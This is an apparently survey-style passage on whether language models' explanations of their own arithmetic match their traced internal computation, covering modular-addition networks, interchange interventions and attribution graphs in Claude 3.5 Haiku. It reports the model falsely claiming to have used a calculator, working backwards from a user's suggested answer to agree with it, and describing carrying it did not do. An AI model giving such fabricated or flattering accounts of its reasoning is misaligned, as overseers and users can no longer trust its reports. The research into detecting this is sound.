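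A model that estimates would make these errors in the same places as one that uses the school method and sometimes forgets to carry, so the errors don't prove that the models use the school method. In 347 + 256, the first digit of the answer depends on whether 47 + 56 reaches 100. That sum is 103, so a slightly low estimate gives a first digit of 5 instead of 6. Under the study's definition, this is a close carry error, because the tens column sums to 10 once it includes the carry from the units. A column sums to 9 or 10, including any carry, exactly when the sum of that column and those to its right is within about a tenth of the point where a carry begins, which is where a rough estimate is most likely to go wrong.

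## Whether a network has one true algorithm

An auditor who compares a model's explanation with the algorithm behind its answer assumes that there is only one such algorithm. The accounts of addition in Llama models cast doubt on this assumption, because the same neurons can look like a collection of rules or like parts of a rotation. Researchers have disagreed similarly about much smaller networks, where they can inspect every weight and try every input.

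### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They concluded that some of the networks used the rotation method, which they call the clock, and that others used another, the pizza. Networks of both kinds got every test sum right. Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The clock then adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying coordinates, while the pizza finds the point halfway between the numbers, which requires only adding and halving.

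In the earlier example of 5 + 9 mod 12, the two numbers sit at 150° and 270°, so the point halfway between them lies at 210°, at half the circle's radius. For 1 + 1, which also gives 2, the halfway point is on the circle at 30°. These directions are exactly opposite, so both points lie on one line through the centre, as do the halfway points of all other pairs that add up to 2. Each answer has its own line, and the network only needs to find the line nearest to the halfway point. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza.

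The two methods give a candidate answer *c* different scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm's score is the distance from the centre of the circle to the point halfway between the two numbers. It is 1 for 1 + 1 and 0.5 for 5 + 9. It is 0 for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, and the method fails because their halfway point is the centre whatever their sum. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same halfway point but sum to 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different step sizes, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

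The formulas suggest two tests. Under the pizza method, the score of the correct answer should depend on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the difference explains all the variation in the score, to 1, where it explains none. A typical pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical clock network 0.85. They also compared the effects of making the same small change to each number's position. The pizza method uses only the sum of the two positions, so the effects should match. Their similarity was 99 percent in the pizza network and 33 percent in the clock network.

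The method a network learned depended on its design. Networks tended to learn the pizza method when Zhong and colleagues weakened their attention, the part that can multiply, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock method. Some networks may use one method on some circles and the other on the rest. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task placed the numbers on clean circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods of the others for later study.

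Two later papers dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of a more general method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to some of the candidates, and only the right answer fits all the groups. The Chinese remainder theorem is an exact version of this. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13. The networks' version is approximate, because the neurons' periods need not divide the modulus. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to implementations of breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph, that use different data structures.

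Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that networks don't learn the clock in practice. They examined all the neurons with the same period together, in hundreds of networks. They also analysed two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled a clock and the other a pizza. In both, the inputs to the neurons formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle, as the pizza method predicts. If this is right, the rotation account of modular addition is correct about the circles but wrong about how the network combines them.

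The two published networks still gave different results on Zhong and colleagues' tests. Whether that difference amounts to a different algorithm depends partly on how one defines "algorithm", and further measurements alone may not settle it.

### Two accounts of shuffling

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set with a rule that combines any two members into a third and meets a few other conditions. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Researchers have trained small networks to predict the combined shuffle, and have disagreed about how the networks do it.

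According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the network represents each of the two shuffles as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, then multiplies the matrices and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. Rotation is a special case because it can be written as a two-by-two matrix. The main evidence was that a formula based on these matrices explained 85 percent of the variation in the network's output scores, and removing the remaining 15 percent did not harm the network's performance.

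Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a simple part that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. In their account, each neuron checks whether a card moves from one particular place to another. For example, one neuron might check whether the two shuffles together move the fifth card to first place. It compares the place where the first shuffle puts the fifth card with the place from which the second shuffle takes the card that ends up first. If the two places are the same, the answer is yes.

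The neuron makes this comparison by adding two numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the first shuffle puts the fifth card | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Where the second shuffle takes the new first card from | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when the places match. A positive total activates the neuron, which counts against every answer in which the fifth card ends up first. These neurons output zero for a negative total, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of places, the network can identify the combined shuffle.

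This account makes unusual predictions, which Stander and colleagues tested on 128 networks. Reversing the signs of both numbers should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent, but reversing only one should ruin the comparison, and accuracy fell to zero. Letting the neurons respond to negative totals as strongly as to positive ones should improve the networks, and it reduced their remaining error. They also showed that the matrix formula fits the output scores so well because the number of checks on which two shuffles agree rises and falls with the quantity in the formula. The formula would therefore fit even if the network never multiplied a matrix.

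Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together. In their combined account, the network uses the matrices, but only through their effect on a small set of points. Each matrix moves these points into one another's places. This mechanism produces both the matrix patterns and the place patterns.

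Wu and colleagues also introduced a stricter test. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to write a program that uses their explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy faster than trying every input. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The program based on Stander and colleagues' account couldn't guarantee an accuracy above 0 percent for any of them. The program based on Wu and colleagues' own account guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out not to fit the account. However, a failed guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because the program's assumptions about whatever the explanation leaves open may be too pessimistic.

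Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the place account could not be true, and got results in the same direction as before. An explanation can therefore pass well-designed interventions and still be wrong. This matters for audits because the evidence for most known algorithms in language models comes from interventions.

### Many explanations for one network

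Better evidence might still show that one account in these disputes is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of evidence can single out one explanation at all. They used networks small enough to examine exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another way is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

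Researchers usually search for an explanation in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. They first looked for circuits that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logical operations such as "and" and "or". On average, a circuit had 536 interpretations consistent with its activity.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for each in the network. They tested each algorithm with *interchange interventions*, in which they patched the network, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checked whether the network and algorithm still gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

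When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number. Preferring simpler interpretations did not narrow them to one.

These counts overstate the problem for an auditor, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in the network as two incompatible explanations. A statement such as "I checked that they were not both true" doesn't include a location, so only differences between algorithms matter. "Exclusive or" also has only four combinations of inputs, so researchers have few chances to rule out an explanation. But two different algorithms both passed an interchange test perfectly, and that result does apply to audits. Méloux and colleagues note that anyone who expects the problem to disappear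 in larger models has to show why it would.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about interchange interventions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. These interventions require a mapping that specifies which activity in the network corresponds to which quantity in the algorithm. If the mapping can be any reversible function of the activity in each layer, then for any network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs, some mapping aligns the two perfectly. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activity, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activity that produces it.

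The mapping can succeed because it does the computation itself. Since every input produces distinct activity, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input, compute the algorithm's steps, and set the activity to produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues fitted flexible mappings to untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name "Mary". The models matched an algorithm for this task in 100 percent of interchange interventions, although they could not do the task.

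A perfect match is therefore not evidence on its own. If a model adds correctly and meets the conditions, an auditor with an unrestricted mapping could find the schoolbook carry in it, and could declare any explanation of its sums faithful.

Another, simpler reason a model may not have one algorithm for a task is that it may use different ones for different inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit using a mixture of additions and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one that preserved 92 percent of the model's performance on addition and 70 percent on the boxes, measured by output scores. But a circuit found on additions alone was useless for the boxes. The search had merged two mechanisms into one circuit, which could not be detected from the scores.

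Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as the same question in the active and the passive voice. Each variant's circuit worked for the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs, taken across three models. In most of the rest, only one of the two circuits transferred. Addition looked more uniform, with both circuits transferring in three of the five pairs tested and one transferring in the other two. An auditor should therefore compare a model's explanation with evidence about the same kind of input, because a model could correctly describe its method for small sums but use another for large ones.

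### Narrowing the choice

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to restrict the mapping. Most studies allow only linear mappings, which take weighted sums of the network's activity and so can do little computation of their own. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply to linear mappings, but they object that networks may store some information in nonlinear form, which these mappings would miss. They call this a dilemma, because a strict mapping may miss the real algorithm and a loose one will find any algorithm.

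The linear restriction has worked well in practice so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports nonlinear representations in small networks but no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a quantity of this kind nonlinearly. A linear mapping can pick out the plane in which each circle of the number helix lies, so the restriction doesn't exclude the accounts of addition by rotation, although Sutter and colleagues count the helix as evidence of nonlinear storage. Untrained networks can also serve as a control. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. An algorithm is more likely to describe something a model has learned if it fits the trained model through a simple mapping but fits an untrained one only through a complicated mapping.

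Different algorithms make different mistakes, so researchers can also test whether an explanation predicts the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) applied this test to well-known circuits, including a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they replaced the model's activity outside each circuit with averages, this circuit and three found by automated methods matched the model's answers on at least 97 percent of the sentences it completed correctly, but on only 11 to 42 percent of those it got wrong.

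The model could choose only between the two names, so a circuit that failed to reproduce a mistake gave the right answer. These circuits show how the task could be done well but omit whatever caused the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues restored some of the missing attention heads at particular positions in the sentence. On new sentences, this raised agreement with the model from 14 to 75 percent where the model was wrong and lowered it by less than half a percentage point where the model was right.

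An explanation that predicts a network's mistakes can still be wrong. In some of these experiments, simply biasing the circuit towards the wrong name reproduced as many mistakes as more principled repairs. The test is more convincing when an explanation predicts a failure that nobody has looked for, as Quirke and Barez's did.

Researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty by building the network themselves with a compiler such as Tracr. One Tracr program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the resulting network, one part marks each x and another averages the marks. InterpBench is a collection of test networks made by retraining Tracr's networks so that their weights look more like those of ordinary models, while each part keeps its role.

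These networks cannot explain themselves, so *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used four language models as outside observers to explain them. The models could run experiments on 84 InterpBench networks, and the researchers told them which parts to examine. The best model correctly described the overall task of 83 percent of the networks. Descriptions of individual parts were much less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. An observer with full access to a network's internals can therefore describe its function correctly but get the steps wrong.

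Compiling a network from a program doesn't make that program the only algorithm that describes it either. Sutter and colleagues' proof covers networks in general, so a flexible mapping could also find other algorithms in a compiled network that meets the proof's conditions. But there is more reason to call the program the network's true algorithm, because it determined the weights. Ordinary language models aren't compiled from a program, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

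### Judging a statement without a unique answer

An auditor can often reject a statement without knowing which account of a network is right. Suppose a network that adds modulo 12 could talk, and that the evidence leaves open whether it uses the clock or the pizza:

| Statement about 5 + 9 mod 12 | If it uses the clock | If it uses the pizza |
|---|---|---|
| "I placed both numbers on a circle" | True | True |
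| "I added their angles" | True | False |
| "I found the point halfway between them" | False | True |
| "I added them to get 14, then subtracted 12" | False | False |

The last statement is false whichever method the network uses, because neither ever produces 14 as a value distinct from 2. It is also the most plausible of the four, and it would be roughly right for Llama 3.1 8B, which answers calendar questions by first computing the ordinary sum. The auditor can accept the statement about the circle but has to leave the other two undecided.

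A rejection of this kind depends on which mappings the auditor allows. If any mapping is allowed, someone could always construct one under which the network computes 14 and subtracts 12. The auditor therefore has to decide which mappings count before looking at the statement, and the verdict holds only for those mappings.

Two different descriptions can also both be true when one is more detailed than the other. If McCracken and colleagues are right, "it narrows the answer down with several periodic clues" is true of both methods in the table, and "it finds the halfway point" adds detail for one of them. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way. A model that gives the less detailed description has not made a mistake, just as a programmer can correctly say that a program uses breadth-first search without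 mentioning the data structure.

This tolerance lets vague statements pass too easily. "I combined the two numbers" is true of every method of addition, so a model that knew nothing about its own workings could say it and be right close to 100 percent of the time. To learn anything from the answer, the auditor has to ask for enough detail that some plausible replies would be false, and choose that level of detail before reading the reply.

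## Addition and square roots in Claude 3.5 Haiku: traced computation against stated method

Unlike the small networks that add by rotating or carrying, Claude 3.5 Haiku can describe in words how it did a sum. Anthropic released the model, its lightweight one at the time, in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of its computation on a wide range of tasks. For four short calculations, they also compared the traced computation with the model's own description. The two matched for one calculation, a square root, but not for the other three.

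### Making and testing an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a partial map of how a model got from one prompt to one token of its output. It shows which features influenced which others, and how strongly. Its units are features because a single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

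1. Train a second network to imitate the model's neurons. It reads the model's activity and tries to reproduce what the neurons output, using features of which only a few are active at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and its normalised error was 21.7 percent.
2. Run the model on a prompt and put the imitation in place of the neurons. Add a correction wherever the two differ, and keep the model's attention (which earlier tokens it draws on) exactly as it was. On this prompt, the corrected imitation then gives the same output as the model.
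3. Calculate the influences. With attention fixed, the influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is a simple product:

   influence of *s* on *t* = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The influences on a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this total passes a threshold. Researchers then remove whatever contributes little, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. They label the remaining features by hand and group those that play similar roles.

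Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. For arithmetic, they could label features more accurately by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds to a particular total makes a diagonal line on such a plot, and one that responds to only one of the two numbers makes a horizontal or vertical line. The plots exposed errors in labels based on texts alone. For example, Ameisen and colleagues had labeled a feature as responding to sums ending in 5, when it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

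The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppress a group of features in the model itself and check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. Some of these checks cannot fail because the procedure holds part of the network fixed during the intervention, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output.

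### How the model added 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Its features for "add something near 57" activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates features for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit. Its features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues give a slightly fuller version, with a third path that estimates the size more precisely than the first.

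The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. Suppose a single feature read both numbers directly and had to respond whenever they added up to 5. Its total input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Write T(1, 4) for its total on 1 + 4. Then

T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = T(1, 3) + T(2, 4)

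because the same four contributions appear on both sides. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. No feature can therefore recognise a sum in one step. The model can instead recognise particular pairs first and then collect all the pairs that lead to the same result.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for either number's last digit weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for "near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the features for either number's rough size weakened the size path and did not affect the last digit. The outputs are harder to interpret. When "ends in 6" was suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, it should have answered 92 when "ends in 9" was suppressed, but it answered 91.

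Stronger evidence comes from a text with no plus sign. In an experiment reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model was completing a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal whose year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. The same feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active, and the model completed the year as 1995 with a probability of 98.6 percent. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, 1998 became the most likely year, at 66.6 percent. The model therefore uses the same feature for addition in quite different contexts.

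### What the model said about it

In a conversation, Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in one word, and it replied 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it had got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to make 9.

A model might add differently in a conversation than it does when it completes a bare sum, so the researchers also traced the 95 in the conversation. They found the same features for the inputs, the pair of last digits and the sum. The question about the method could not have changed the calculation, because it came after the answer. But the researchers traced only the answer, so their graph does not show how the model produced its explanation about carrying.

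The researchers suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding emerged as training adjusted the network's weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the model had to learn mental arithmetic without such written guidance.

The same kind of training adjusts the weights for both adding and explaining addition, so the two skills are less distinct than they sound. But they are learned from different material. Many people have written about how they carried the 1, while no text describes what happened inside this network as it added, so a model that imitates human writing will describe carrying whether or not it uses that method.

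This account fits the single reply, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test it. One could test it by changing how a model adds without changing the explanations in its training text. If the account is right, the model's explanation should stay the same.

### Whether "I carried the 1" is a fair summary

Some of the model's explanation does match the graph:

| What the model said | What the graph contains |
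|---|---|
| It added 6 and 9 | A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| This made 15 | "The sum ends in 5", with no sign of the 1 |
| It carried the 1 | Nothing that passes from the last digit to the tens |
| It added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9 | An estimate based on the size of both whole numbers |

The model's statement about carrying is informative only if it means that the model added the digits in columns and passed a 1 from the ones to the tens. One could also use "carrying" loosely, to mean accounting in some way for 6 + 9 being more than 10, which is why the answer begins with 9 and not 8. But any correct method has to do that, including counting on from 36 or looking up the answer in a table.

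Read that way, it has consequences we can check against the interventions. A person who adds in columns and loses track of the ones knows only that the tens make 80 and the ones will add between 0 and 18, so the answer could be anything from 80 to 98. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of only five. The model evidently had another source of information about the size of the sum that did not depend on a carry. The answers 98 and 91 are less helpful, because a carry would also produce a 9 in the tens place.

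*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for reverse-engineering methods, includes a direct search for activity that represents the carry in two-digit addition. It used interchange interventions between pairs of sums. The search at first seemed to succeed in the middle layers of the model tested, but the sums were chosen so that the carry always went together with the tens digit of the answer.

Suppose the researchers copy the activity from 27 + 13 = 40, which has a carry, into 21 + 13 = 34, which doesn't. The answer would change from 34 to 44 whether the activity represented the carry or the tens digit of 40. Activity from 58 + 27 = 85 would distinguish the two, because a carry would again give 44 while the tens digit would give 84. When the researchers used random pairs of sums, in which the carry and the answer were unrelated, the test failed completely. They concluded that they had probably found the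 tens digit.

This agrees with the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, though a failed search cannot prove that there is no carry. The model probably described one part of its method correctly, the pairing of 6 with 9, and got the rest wrong. It could have given a faithful answer just as briefly by saying that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 and that the total is in the low nineties.

### Three chains of thought

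The model's account of its addition was an after-the-fact explanation. Lindsey and colleagues also examined three chains of thought in which the model had to multiply a number by 5 and round down to a whole number. The number was the square root of 0.64 in one problem and the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly, in the other two. In all three, they traced a single token, the 8 in the first decimal place of the number.

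The user asked the model to check an answer of 4 that they had worked out by hand. The model wrote that the square root of 0.64 is 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. It did take the square root as it said. In the graph, features for 64 and for taking a square root lead to a feature for "the square root of 64 is 8", which leads to the output.

When no answer was suggested, the model wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine, about −0.8939, and gave −5 as the final answer. It had no calculator. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, and the answer looks like a guess. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They add that the model may have done some computation that their method missed. It could, for instance, have favoured certain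 digits because the cosines of random numbers are most often close to 1 or −1.

**The cosine with a suggestion.** This time the user claimed to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 is about 4, and that the user was right. In the graph, the 8 in 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the 5 in the upcoming multiplication. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give the user's answer. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

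To test this last graph, they suppressed five groups of features one at a time: those for 4, for 5, for dividing by 5, for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", and for writing 8. Without suppression, the model gave 8 a probability of 67 percent. In every case, suppression made a digit other than 8 the most likely.

The square root and the second cosine show why tracing is useful. In both, the user suggested 4, and the model wrote 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and agreed. Someone who read only the steps and couldn't check the cosine would have no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

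There is also a way to tell them apart without looking inside the model, which is to change the suggestion. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the results:

| User's suggestion | Cosine the model wrote | Its answer | Square root the model wrote | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

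The model's value for the cosine was always the user's suggestion divided by 5, while its value for the square root did not change with the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the model pointed out that its result for the square root differed from the user's and kept its answer of 4, although when the user suggested 3, it first wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect.

The third row also shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee honest steps. The model correctly answered 3 to the cosine problem, but only because the user had given that answer. Its cosine of 0.6 was as false as the others.

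An outsider with no access to the model's internals could have run this test and guessed the division by 5 from the numbers. The graph adds direct evidence that the model performed the division internally, and it gave the researchers the idea for the test. No similar test exists for the cosine without a suggestion, because there is nothing to vary, but it is clear even without a graph that the model made up the calculator.

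### How strong the evidence is

The claims about what the model did are better supported than the claims about what it did not do. Interventions show that the last-digit features affect the sum and that the user's suggestion affects the cosine. The claims that the model did not carry and did not calculate a cosine depend on finding no sign of either, and the method misses a good deal. The corrections contain whatever the imitation network fails to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. The evidence against carrying is stronger than the evidence against calculating a cosine, because the interventions and the search in *MIB* also count against carrying.

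The imitation may also work differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good guide but not an exact one. When they made the same change in the imitation and in the model, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

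The method takes the model's attention as given, which is a more serious gap in some cases than in others. The graph shows that the user's answer of 4 influenced the cosine, but not why the model drew on that answer at all. That reason matters most to an auditor worried about models that tell users what they want to hear. In the addition case, attention mainly brings the two numbers together at the equals sign, so the graph leaves out less of the interesting computation.

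These cases show that a model can give a false account of its own calculation, but not how often this happens, even in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of the successes. They also had a clear idea of what they would find in the chains of thought before they looked.

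For addition, the evidence about how the model computes is much stronger than the evidence about how it says it computes. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums and found the same kinds of connection among them, so 36 + 59 is not an isolated case. The model's explanation comes from one reply about one sum, so we can't tell whether it would describe carrying every time or sometimes say that it estimated. The researchers also did not use an outside observer or estimate a guess rate, but those controls matter less when the description is wrong.

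### Other and newer models

No published study appears to have traced how another model does addition and compared the result with that model's own explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for addition, though less clearly, in a small 18-layer research model. The pattern neurons in Llama and the other open models also respond to ranges and last digits. These findings make the traced computation more credible, but they add no evidence about how models explain their arithmetic.

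One obstacle is that fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) instead used the language model GPT-5 mini to describe the features of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B and sort them into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. The paper tested the method on 100 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as Texas when the question asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them.

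On arithmetic, however, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. GPT-5 mini had to rely mainly on texts that activate each feature, an approach that also led Anthropic's researchers to mislabel the feature for 6 and 9. Plots over all the sums corrected their mistake, and similar plots might help an automated version too.

Repeating the test on a newer model would raise a further problem, because Anthropic published its account of 36 + 59 in March 2025 and a model developed since then may have been trained on it. Such a model could correctly report that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately, simply by repeating the published account. To rule this out, researchers would need a task whose method nobody has described in print, or a model whose method they had changed themselves.

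## Sorting, table lookup and board games: models trained to answer without steps, then asked

If researchers invent a task, there is no published explanation of it for a model to repeat. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, posted in 2026, uses two invented tasks for this reason. The researchers trained two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on these and two other tasks. The models had to answer without writing any steps, and the researchers then asked them to explain their answers and the rules. Both models became more accurate at all four tasks, but except in sorting, they could not correctly explain what they were doing.

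### The four tasks

The simplest task was sorting four to eight different whole numbers between 1 and 100 into increasing order. The researchers included it as a baseline because a model that cannot explain sorting is unlikely to explain anything harder. The model generates the list over several forward passes, but it has no room to write anything else.

In the table lookup task, every question came with two tables. The first gave a number for each of several Greek letters, and the second gave a colour for each of several numbers. The model received two letters and had to name a colour. Suppose the first table lists α as 9 and β as 4, and the second lists 5 as green and 13 as yellow. The right answer for α and β is green, because 9 − 4 = 5. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, so the models had to learn it from examples.

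Hot Square Capture is a two-player game on a four-by-four board. Each player has one piece, with White starting in corner a1 and Black in the opposite corner, d4. A piece moves one square up, down, left or right, and a player wins by capturing the other piece. A piece can capture only from a "hot" square, one whose column and row numbers add up to an even number. For example, a piece on b2 (2 + 2 = 4) can capture a piece on b3 (2 + 3 = 5), but not the reverse. The researchers used a computer to solve all 480 positions, and 86 percent are draws if neither player makes a mistake.

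The fourth task used chess puzzles from the website Lichess. Each puzzle has a known best continuation, and the models had to give only its first move. The researchers tested the models on the 100 easiest puzzles.

### Why the subtraction gives the firmest standard

Some of these tasks leave a model more freedom than others in how it computes the answer. Hot Square Capture has 480 positions, since two pieces can be placed on 16 squares in 16 × 15 ways and either player can be next to move. A model could memorise a good move for each position without ever representing a hot square. If it did, "I remembered this position" would be a faithful explanation, but anyone grading it against the rules would mark it wrong.

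A model can't do the lookup this way, because the researchers generated new tables for every example. The colour depends only on the difference between the two numbers, and the second table pairs numbers with colours at random, so the model has to identify the entry for 5 to answer "green". The researchers also tested the models on a kind of table that was not in the training data, to check that the models had learned a general procedure. An auditor can therefore look for three intermediate values in an explanation: the two numbers from the first table and their difference.

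Even here, the network could find the answer in more than one way. It could subtract 4 from 9, or search the second table for a number that gives 9 when added to 4. Both methods select 5, so "I added the two numbers" is false in either case. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions about the computation could be wrong, and they did not look inside the models to confirm them.

### How the researchers questioned the models

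The researchers mixed ordinary instructions and replies into the training data so that the models could still answer questions. After training, they asked each model to justify an answer it had just given and, in the games, to say how its move had changed the board. In a separate conversation, they asked it for the rules of the task, except in chess. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the replies using a copy of the rules.

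These grades measure whether a reply describes the task accurately, which is not always the same as describing the model accurately. False replies are easier to interpret than true ones. If a model plays well but states rules that would make it play badly, it is not following the rules it states.

For chess and Hot Square Capture, the grades did not improve as the models became more accurate. The models made up rules for Hot Square Capture, such as one that allowed a move if "the square between the two pieces is a hot square". In chess, Llama referred to pieces only by their squares, as "the a1" or "c2", and gave reasons that were partly unreadable and partly invented. gpt-oss-20b's explanations became harder to read as training went on.

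Both models could usually state the sorting rule. As an example of their unreliability, the study quotes a reply that said the elements were in "lexicographical order", sorted by length and then alphabetically. But this rule also puts whole numbers in increasing order (7, 12, 85, 100), because a shorter number is always smaller and numbers of the same length have the same order alphabetically as by size. The reply therefore describes the right function in an odd way. Without looking inside the model, we can't tell whether it describes the steps any worse than "I sorted them by size" does.

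### How much of this is guessing

Even the correct replies about sorting may not reflect any knowledge of the computation, because increasing order is the first rule most people would think of for a list of numbers. When the model justifies its answer, it could also infer the rule from the sorted list already in the conversation. Asking about the rules in a separate conversation removes the list, but the rule is still just as easy to guess.

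The researchers measured the problem almost by accident, with a version of the lookup that required the model to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. After training, the model named the right rule in a substantial fraction of its replies. But it had named addition at a similar rate before any training, so the result was not the success the researchers first took it for.

Suppose a model names addition in 40 percent of replies before training and 42 percent after. The second figure alone would suggest that the model can often report what it learned. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit of explanations as a share of the possible improvement, and by that measure the gain here is only (0.42 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.03.

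The two versions of the lookup differ in a single step, which makes them useful to compare. A model that reports its own computation should name subtraction about as often as addition, while one that guesses should do well only when the rule is obvious. Researchers could build similar pairs for other tasks and use them without access to a model's internals.

### Narrow learning and damaged speech

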